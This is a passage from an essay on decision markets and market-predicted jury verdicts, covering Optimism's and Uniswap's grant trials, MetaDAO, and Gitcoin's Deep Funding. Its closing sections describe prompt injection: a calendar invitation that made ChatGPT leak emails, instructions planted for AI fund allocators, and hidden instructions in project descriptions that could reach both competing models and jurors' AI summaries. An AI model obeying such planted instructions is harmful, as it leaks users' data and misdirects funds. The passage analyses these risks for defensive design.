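Because the choice is partly random, an organization must sometimes do what it believes to be worse, an objection raised in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023). With forecasts of 60 and 55, choosing the weaker option 5% of the time lowers the expected result by a quarter of a point. A DAO that makes dozens of small grants could accept that. A board is unlikely to dismiss a good chief executive because of a random draw, and it can't secretly draw again, since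 *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) shows that honest forecasting depends on traders trusting that every option has a real chance of being chosen. Random choice also makes subsidies riskier. A market maker that could lose at most $10 in an ordinary market could lose $200 on an option with a 5% chance and $1,000 on one with a 1% chance, although its average loss stays small.

### What happened when groups tried it

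Optimism, a network built on top of Ethereum, ran one of the best-documented trials between March and June 2025. Forecasters estimated how much each of 22 projects would grow over 84 days if it received 100,000 of Optimism's OP tokens, and the five projects with the highest estimates got the grants. Growth meant the increase in "total value locked", the money users had deposited with a project on Optimism's family of networks. Forecasters bought UP tokens if they thought the current estimate was too low and DOWN tokens if they thought it was too high. They used play money, though Optimism promised real rewards to the most accurate forecasters. Optimism's Grants Council separately picked five projects from the same list.

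Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* reports 5,898 trades and 430 forecasters, excluding 4,122 suspected bots. The market and the Council each picked five projects, two of which were the same. Deposits in the market's five grew by about $32.5 million more than deposits in the Council's five. Most of that difference came from one project, Balancer & Beets, which the Council had ranked sixth, one point short of selection. The market also picked the worst performer on either list.

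The forecasts were far too high. Traders expected the five winners to gain about $239 million between them, and they gained about $31 million. Rocket Pool had the highest forecast, $59 million, but recorded no deposits under the official definition, apparently because people confused deposits in Rocket Pool with deposits of its token elsewhere. Optimism blamed play money, which let traders exaggerate without risking real money, and the chance to steer grants by inflating a forecast. A Council participant replied that the Council had worked from little more than names on a spreadsheet, and that randomly chosen projects would have made a better comparison group.

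The wording of the question seems to me a bigger problem. Forecasters were asked how much each project would grow with a grant, but not how much it would grow without one, so a project that was going to grow anyway looked like an excellent use of money. Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* suggests that this mattered. It compared projects on either side of the cut-off, where the fifth and sixth had almost identical forecasts but only the fifth received a grant. Funded projects seemed to grow more, but the effect was no longer statistically significant once the analysts adjusted for each project's earlier growth. Five funded projects are too few to rule out a real benefit. Still, the trial mostly tested whether a crowd could identify projects that would grow, rather than projects that a grant would help.

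The Uniswap Foundation, which supports a large cryptocurrency exchange, followed in July with a real-money trial. Its *Conditional Funding Markets launch for Unichain lending protocols* explains that traders chose which of four lending services should receive $100,000. According to Schreder (2025), in *Builder Update #34*, 29 forecasters traded more than $70,000 in five days and chose Morpho, whose deposits reached $207 million, 11.8% above the forecast. This forecast was far more accurate than those in Optimism's trial, but it is only one, and the forecasts for the three services that weren't chosen could never be checked. Schreder also mentions trouble with insiders taking part. The Uniswap Foundation (2025) had committed $250,000 to Butter, the company that built the markets for both trials, which is more than the grant the markets allocated.

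MetaDAO, on the Solana blockchain, has the longest record. It uses the price of a group's own token as M. Traders buy and sell the token in two conditional markets, one for if a proposal passes and one for if it fails. Bankless' *The Beauty of Futarchy* (2025) reports that the proposal passes if the price in the "pass" market is at least 3% higher than in the "fail" market. Traders have used these markets to approve destroying some tokens against a team's wishes and to liquidate a venture called mtnCapital. Galaxy's *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom* reports that decision markets governed $50.5 million across 22 DAOs by October 2026.

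One early attempt at manipulation failed. According to Solana Compass' *The Rise of MetaDAO*, a trader who wanted to buy $50,000 of MetaDAO's tokens below the market price spent $250,000 pushing up the "pass" price, but others traded against him. Traders are supposed to stop rich manipulators this way, but *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* shows how they could fail. Suppose a proposer asks for $1 million for useless consulting and must overpay by 4 cents a token to keep the "pass" price above the threshold. Opponents would have to sell more than 25 million tokens to make the attack lose money. If they sell only 10 million, the proposer overpays by $400,000 to get $1 million. A commenter objected that holders would mark the token down much further, because a group that pays one such demand will probably face more. The post concludes that somebody has to screen proposals.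 MetaDAO has six keyholders who can do this, and any three of them can remove or cancel a proposal, according to a filing summarized by Blockworks.

None of this shows whether MetaDAO's groups made better decisions than they would have by voting. We can't observe how the same groups would have done with voting, and nobody randomly chose which groups would use futarchy.

### Where AI traders would help

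AI traders could help most with thin trading, especially on unlikely options. In the $10 market described earlier, a trader who corrected a price from 50% to 80% expected to make $2.78. If the bet has a 96% chance of being refunded, the expected profit falls to 11 cents. No person would bother for that amount, but an AI run costing 10 cents would barely cover its cost. Cheap AI traders could keep prices sensible for every applicant on a long list. They could also notice that a proposer was propping up a price, but they would still need a great deal of capital to sell 25 million tokens.

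Better forecasters would not remove the confounding. In the example of good and bad times, 72 and 48 are the correct prices for those contracts, so skilled AIs would only reach them sooner. The group can change what the prices measure only by changing how it decides, through better timing or random draws.

Traders also can't correct for a bad measure. A project judged on deposits can spend its grant on rewards for depositors who leave once the contest ends, and a good forecaster will predict that and bet on the project. On Optimism's forum, a critic discussing the *Season 8 Council and Board Mandate Guidance* noted that Beets had scored poorly with the Council because it used its tokens inefficiently, yet counted as a success for futarchy. Whoever picks the measure therefore has a lot of power, and *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) warns that a handful of people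 may pick it even if a routine vote approves their choice.

A token's price is harder to game because it reflects everything traders think the group is worth, but it isn't sensitive enough to judge minor decisions, as Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana* points out. If a grant would make a $10 million DAO $5,000 more valuable, the token should rise by 0.05%, one sixtieth of MetaDAO's threshold. The routine decisions for which Buterin most wanted AI traders therefore need either narrower measures, which are easier to game, or a person to judge the result.

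## Can a market stand in for costly human judgment?

Some questions have no outcome to measure. Whether a post is a scam, or how much a piece of software has contributed to Ethereum, depends on what sensible people would conclude after looking into it. For these cases, Buterin proposes that traders predict the verdict of a trusted group, which needs to judge only a few of the questions. He credits the idea to Hanson and calls it distilled human judgment. The word "distilled" comes from AI, where engineers train a small model to imitate a large one.

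### Judging one question in 10,000

Suppose a platform has 10,000 disputed posts a day, and a jury of nine people needs an hour to judge each one, so judging them all would take 90,000 person-hours. The platform instead opens a small subsidized market on whether the jury would remove each post, and hides the post if the price of "yes" is above 50 cents. The jury judges only one post, chosen at random, which takes nine person-hours, and its verdict settles the bets on that post. Since traders don't know which post the jury will judge, they have to take every post seriously. In *Deep Funding*, Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta compare the traders to a student who must study every topic because any of them could be on the exam.

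For the bets on the other 9,999 posts, the essay suggests refunding them, paying everyone nothing, or settling each market at 0 or 1, whichever is closer to its average price.

Settling a market by its average price gives traders a reason to guess what other traders will guess instead of what the jury would decide. Suppose "yes" trades at 60 cents and a trader is certain that the jury would keep the post, which makes "no" the correct answer. Buying "no" for 40 cents still loses money unless the jury happens to hear the case or the average price falls below 50 cents. If the trader expects other people to keep the price high, buying "yes" for 60 cents is a better bet.

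Refunds avoid that problem, but traders then earn almost nothing. If the jury hears one case in 10,000 and the platform refunds the rest, the expected profit in the earlier $10 market falls from $2.78 to about 0.03 cents. An AI that spent 10 cents researching each post would spend $1,000 a day to earn $2.78.

The platform could make up for this by multiplying the stakes by 10,000. It would again pay an average of $2.78 per post, or $27,800 a day, and could lose up to $100,000 on the one post the jury hears. Sampling therefore reduces the jury's work without reducing what the platform pays traders. That may still be a good deal, because $27,800 is only 31 cents for each hour of jury work avoided. The design is cheapest where one piece of research answers thousands of questions. A program that recognizes a common scam for a thousandth of a cent could make a profit even at the original stakes.

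### Moderators and voters who rarely have to act

Buterin considered using markets for moderation long before the 2024 essay. *Applications of Security Deposits and Prediction Markets You Might Not Have Thought About* (Buterin, 2015) credits Vlad Zamfir with many of the ideas behind using prediction markets to curate content. In *Prediction markets for content curation DAOs* (2018), Buterin looked for a fast way to filter out spam, scams and impersonations without depending on a central authority. Downvotes were too slow and too easy to fake with extra accounts, so he proposed turning votes into bets on what a group of moderators would decide. According to the summary in *Curating content with prediction markets*, markets would handle about 99% of content and the moderators would rule on the rest.

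The 2018 version had no subsidy. People who bet wrongly paid those who bet correctly, so a vote that nobody opposed earned nothing. This stopped people from making money by approving everything, but it also left nobody paid for catching obvious spam, because nobody would bet in its favour. A developer who tried the model on the Reddit forum r/ethtrader raised this problem in the discussion of Buterin's proposal, and added that each unopposed vote still cost a transaction fee. Buterin suggested 50-cent bets that would stay off the blockchain until someone took the other side. That would save the fee, but the person who spotted the spam would still earn nothing. The subsidy in the 2024 essay addresses this problem.

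The essay also suggests combining markets with Community Notes. Getting users who usually disagree to approve the same correction takes time, and a false post can spread widely in the meantime. Traders could predict whether a note would eventually win approval, and the platform could show the note provisionally if the price was high. Community Notes volunteers already rate many notes for free, so their ratings could settle far more than one market in 10,000, and traders would have a better chance of being paid. But volunteers who had placed bets would have a financial reason to rate notes dishonestly.

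In a DAO, traders would predict how the members would vote, and the members would vote only occasionally, which might give them time to read the proposals. But unlike futarchy, a market that predicts votes will reproduce the voters' mistakes. If members prefer famous projects to useful ones, accurate traders will send the money to the famous ones.

Buterin has since used the same idea to fix the personal tokens discussed earlier, whose prices had no clear meaning. ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin Proposes Merging DAOs and Prediction Markets to Support Creators* reports that in February 2026 he proposed combining DAOs with prediction markets to support writers and other creators. A creator's token would gain value if a DAO of selected creators admitted its issuer, so speculators would try to predict the DAO's decision.

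### Betting on experiments

Scientists have tested a similar use of markets for years. Repeating a published experiment to see whether the result holds up can take months, so organizers have given researchers money to bet on which results would replicate. *Predicting Replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) combined four such projects covering 103 findings. If a price above 50% counts as a prediction that a finding would replicate, and a price below 50% as a prediction that it wouldn't, the markets were right for 73% of the findings. About half of the findings replicated, so always guessing the same outcome would have been right about half the time.

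The researchers had also answered surveys, which predicted the results almost as well as the market did. The correlation with the actual outcomes was 0.58 for market prices and 0.56 for average survey answers, so betting added little to what surveying the same people had provided.

A later experiment is closer to Buterin's design because its organizers repeated only some of the studies. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the Replicability of Online Experiments Selected by a Decision Market*, had 162 social scientists trade on 41 published experiments. The organizers then repeated the 12 with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest and two chosen at random. Ten of the top 12 replicated, compared with four of the bottom 12, so prices helped predict the results before anyone repeated the experiments. But the organizers repeated 26 of the 41, which gave traders a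 much better chance of being paid than they would have if only one in 10,000 were repeated.

### Scoring a whole list

In February 2025, Buterin's essay *AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel* described a version that doesn't need a separate market for every question. AIs do most of the work by submitting complete lists of answers. A human jury supplies the values by checking a sample, and a fixed formula then scores each list.

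Suppose the task is to divide money among software projects. Each AI gives every project a weight, written *x*. A juror looks at two projects, A and B, and says that B deserves *r* times as much credit as A. The list's penalty for that comparison is

(ln *x*_B − ln *x*_A − ln *r*)².

The list with the lowest total penalty across all the sampled comparisons wins. If the juror says B deserves 4 times as much as A, a list that gives B twice as much as A gets a penalty of 0.48, and a list that gives B 5 times as much gets 0.05. Because the penalty uses logarithms, overstating the ratio by a factor of two gets the same penalty as understating it by a factor of two.

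Squaring the difference gives extreme opinions a lot of influence. If a juror says 999 instead of 4, the penalty for the list that gives B twice as much rises to 38.6, about 80 times what it was. This became a problem when a real jury started work.

### Deep Funding's jury

Deep Funding is the most direct test of distilled human judgment. It tries to divide money among the open-source projects Ethereum relies on, including obscure code libraries that donors rarely notice. Buterin sponsored it with an initial $250,000, according to *Deep Funding* by Gitcoin, which runs grant programmes for Ethereum software. The first round covered a network of more than 40,000 links between projects.

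Allan Niemerg, who later built the jury's app, writes in *Lessons from Building Verdict* that the first phase took about nine months to collect roughly 650 comparisons from 45 jurors. Jurors disagreed about which of two projects was more valuable 40% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. They agreed much more often about minor libraries, where the differences were larger. They also exaggerated how much more valuable one project was than another. Their median answer was 5 times, but the weights that best fitted all the answers implied a median ratio of only 1.8. One juror rated Solidity, a programming language for Ethereum, 999 times as valuable as Remix, a tool for writing programs in it. The app gave the juror no way to see that, after this answer was combined with the others, Solidity was due about a quarter of all the funding.

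The contestant David Gasquez found a similar problem in the 407 comparisons that entrants could see. In *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, he reports that removing one juror's 17 comparisons changed the projects' scores by 34% on average. Removing any other juror's comparisons changed them by about 5% at most. Most pairs had only one juror, so there was often no second judgment to offset an unusual one.

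AIs predicted this jury fairly well. Gasquez had nine language models make 612 comparisons, and the resulting weights led the public leaderboard for most of the contest without using any jury data. Adding the jury's comparisons didn't improve the score. But Gasquez calculated that fitting weights to the published comparisons would have placed in the top three, even though that method can't be applied to new projects. A high rank was therefore weak evidence that a model had captured what made software valuable.

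Another Gitcoin contest asked AI developers to predict how $1.5 million in grants would be divided. *GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge Retrospective* reports that developers entered 11 models within a 36-hour window and that the best had an error of 0.016, compared with about 0.04 for random guessing. Useful predictors included the number of contributors, how much each had given in past rounds, and how much enthusiasm a project attracted. These are good predictors of popularity, and Buterin had hoped Deep Funding would replace funding decided by popularity contests.

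### From a contest to a market

The organizers then added betting. Yeung and colleagues explain that a contest with prizes encourages people to enter several models and hope one gets lucky. In a market, people must put money behind each prediction, and they can limit their bets to the projects they know about. Yeung and colleagues also argue that prices could be better than the jury verdicts they predict. If traders don't know who the jurors are, they can't anticipate each juror's quirks, so their best strategy is to estimate the project's real value.

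In the trial market, traders bet more than $10,000 on 45 projects. Of the ten model builders given money to trade with, five made a profit and three had small losses, according to *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, the operators' report. The organizers supplied about $44,000 to keep the market running and got back about $38,000. The $6,000 difference comes to $133 per project, which is affordable for major software but far above the few dollars Buterin imagined for minor questions.

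The next round was to divide $350,000 among 98 projects and the libraries they use. The operators give the example of go-ethereum, a program that runs the Ethereum network. If its market weight were 10%, it would receive $35,000. A second market estimates how much of a project's value comes from its own work. If that share were 80%, go-ethereum would keep $28,000 and pass $7,000 to its libraries, in proportions set by a third market.

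The operators say that a project that bids up its own price hands money to better-informed traders. That depends on trading volume, which had reached only $1,500 by the time of their report. Suppose a project that the jury will value at 1% pushes its price up to 2%, which is worth an extra $3,500 in funding. It buys contracts at an average of 1.5 cents and gets back 1 cent on each, losing half a cent per contract. The scheme loses money only if the project has to buy more than 700,000 contracts, which would cost $10,500, or seven times all the trading up to then. Gasquez's notes, *Deep Funding*, also warn that buying at the last minute might be profitable. Yeung and colleagues would have the jury check suspicious prices and override them if necessary, but this takes more of the experts' time.

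Experts' time was the hardest thing to get. Niemerg's new app let anyone with an Ethereum name serve as a juror, and Buterin publicized it. About 50 people logged in and 20 finished. The best answers came from going through the questions with a project's developers, which can't be done on a large scale. Niemerg concluded that motivation mattered more than the app's design and recommended requiring projects to supply a juror before receiving money. These jurors would be better informed, but they would also be judging their competitors.

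Nobody has shown that Deep Funding divides money better than a simpler method. Gasquez (2025), in *Weight Allocation Mechanism Evals*, asks whether its weights are any better than those an expert could write down in ten minutes, and answers that we don't know. Deep Funding could also divide the money directly from the jurors' comparisons, without a market. Buterin still liked the project in March 2026, according to Live Bitcoin News' *Vitalik Backs Gitcoin Deep Funding After GG23 Challenge Win*. He praised it for rewarding merit and keeping humans in control, but said it belonged to a "stable era" in which large groups agree to put money into a single system.

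### Why not put one AI in charge?

Buterin prefers simple, public rules under which anyone can enter an AI and a human jury decides which ones did well, an approach that fits the aims of d/acc. People who distrust each other's models might still accept the same rules, and a better model can replace an old one without a political fight. If AIs can predict a jury, a DAO could more easily choose one good model and let it decide, but Buterin's main objection is that someone has to choose the model, and whoever controls it then controls the money.

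Buterin also thinks a single AI is too easy to manipulate. In September 2025, after a demonstration showed that a malicious calendar invitation could make ChatGPT leak private emails, he wrote on X that if an AI allocated funding, people would plant instructions to give them all the money wherever it might read them. His alternative was an open market of models where anyone could trigger a spot check by a human jury. If a hidden instruction fooled one model, the owner of another could profit by noticing.

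Deep Funding follows this plan, but a few people still have a lot of power. Anyone can submit a judgment, but a committee of three decides which judgments count, and two of its members can appoint new members. One of the three also operates the round, and the other two came from a guild whose projects were in the trial and carried over into the new round. The operators call this a stopgap and have asked for a better design. They also added Deep Funding's own software to the list of projects eligible for money. The choice of formula matters too. Gasquez notes that the pilot's formula gave about 30% of the weight to a single collection of technical proposals, which jurors thought unreasonable.

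The AIs also learn what the jury likes, as the design intends. One entrant in the 2026 contest dropped a measure of how much other software depended on each project, after finding that the jury tended to give the most depended-on projects slightly lower weights. That may be sensible, since jurors valued technical specifications that no program directly imports. But an AI rewarded for agreeing with the jury would drop the measure even if the jury was wrong. In June, the organizers published the jury's weights for 50 of the 98 projects. Another entrant copied them, gave the remaining projects almost no weight and reached first place on the public leaderboard. The entrant concluded in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* that "the best model is the jury itself." Verdicts that the organizers had withheld were due to decide the final ranking, so copying might not win.

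A more serious problem is that AI now advises the jury. Niemerg's app shows jurors a recommended answer beside each comparison, based on weights that Gasquez, a contestant, had produced earlier. When developers judge the libraries their project uses, the app fills in AI-generated weights for them to correct, and they typically change four to seven entries. The same AI weights also set the market's opening prices, so the market and the jury may agree only because both started from the same answer and neither moved far. Anas, in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, built a model that treats the pre-filled weights as the best guide, on the assumption that most jurors would probably edit only a few.

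Competition spreads power only if the competitors differ. Leading language models tend to make the same errors, as shown earlier, so a hidden instruction might fool most of them at once. Buterin's safeguard is that a rival can profit by spotting the trick, but this works only if the trick doesn't fool the jury too. Niemerg's app gives jurors AI-written summaries of each project, based partly on a description by the project's own developers. A developer could hide an instruction there that reaches both the competing AIs and the jurors' summary. Jurors could avoid this by examining the software themselves, but they praised the summaries more than any other feature because few knew all 98 projects well enough to judge without help.
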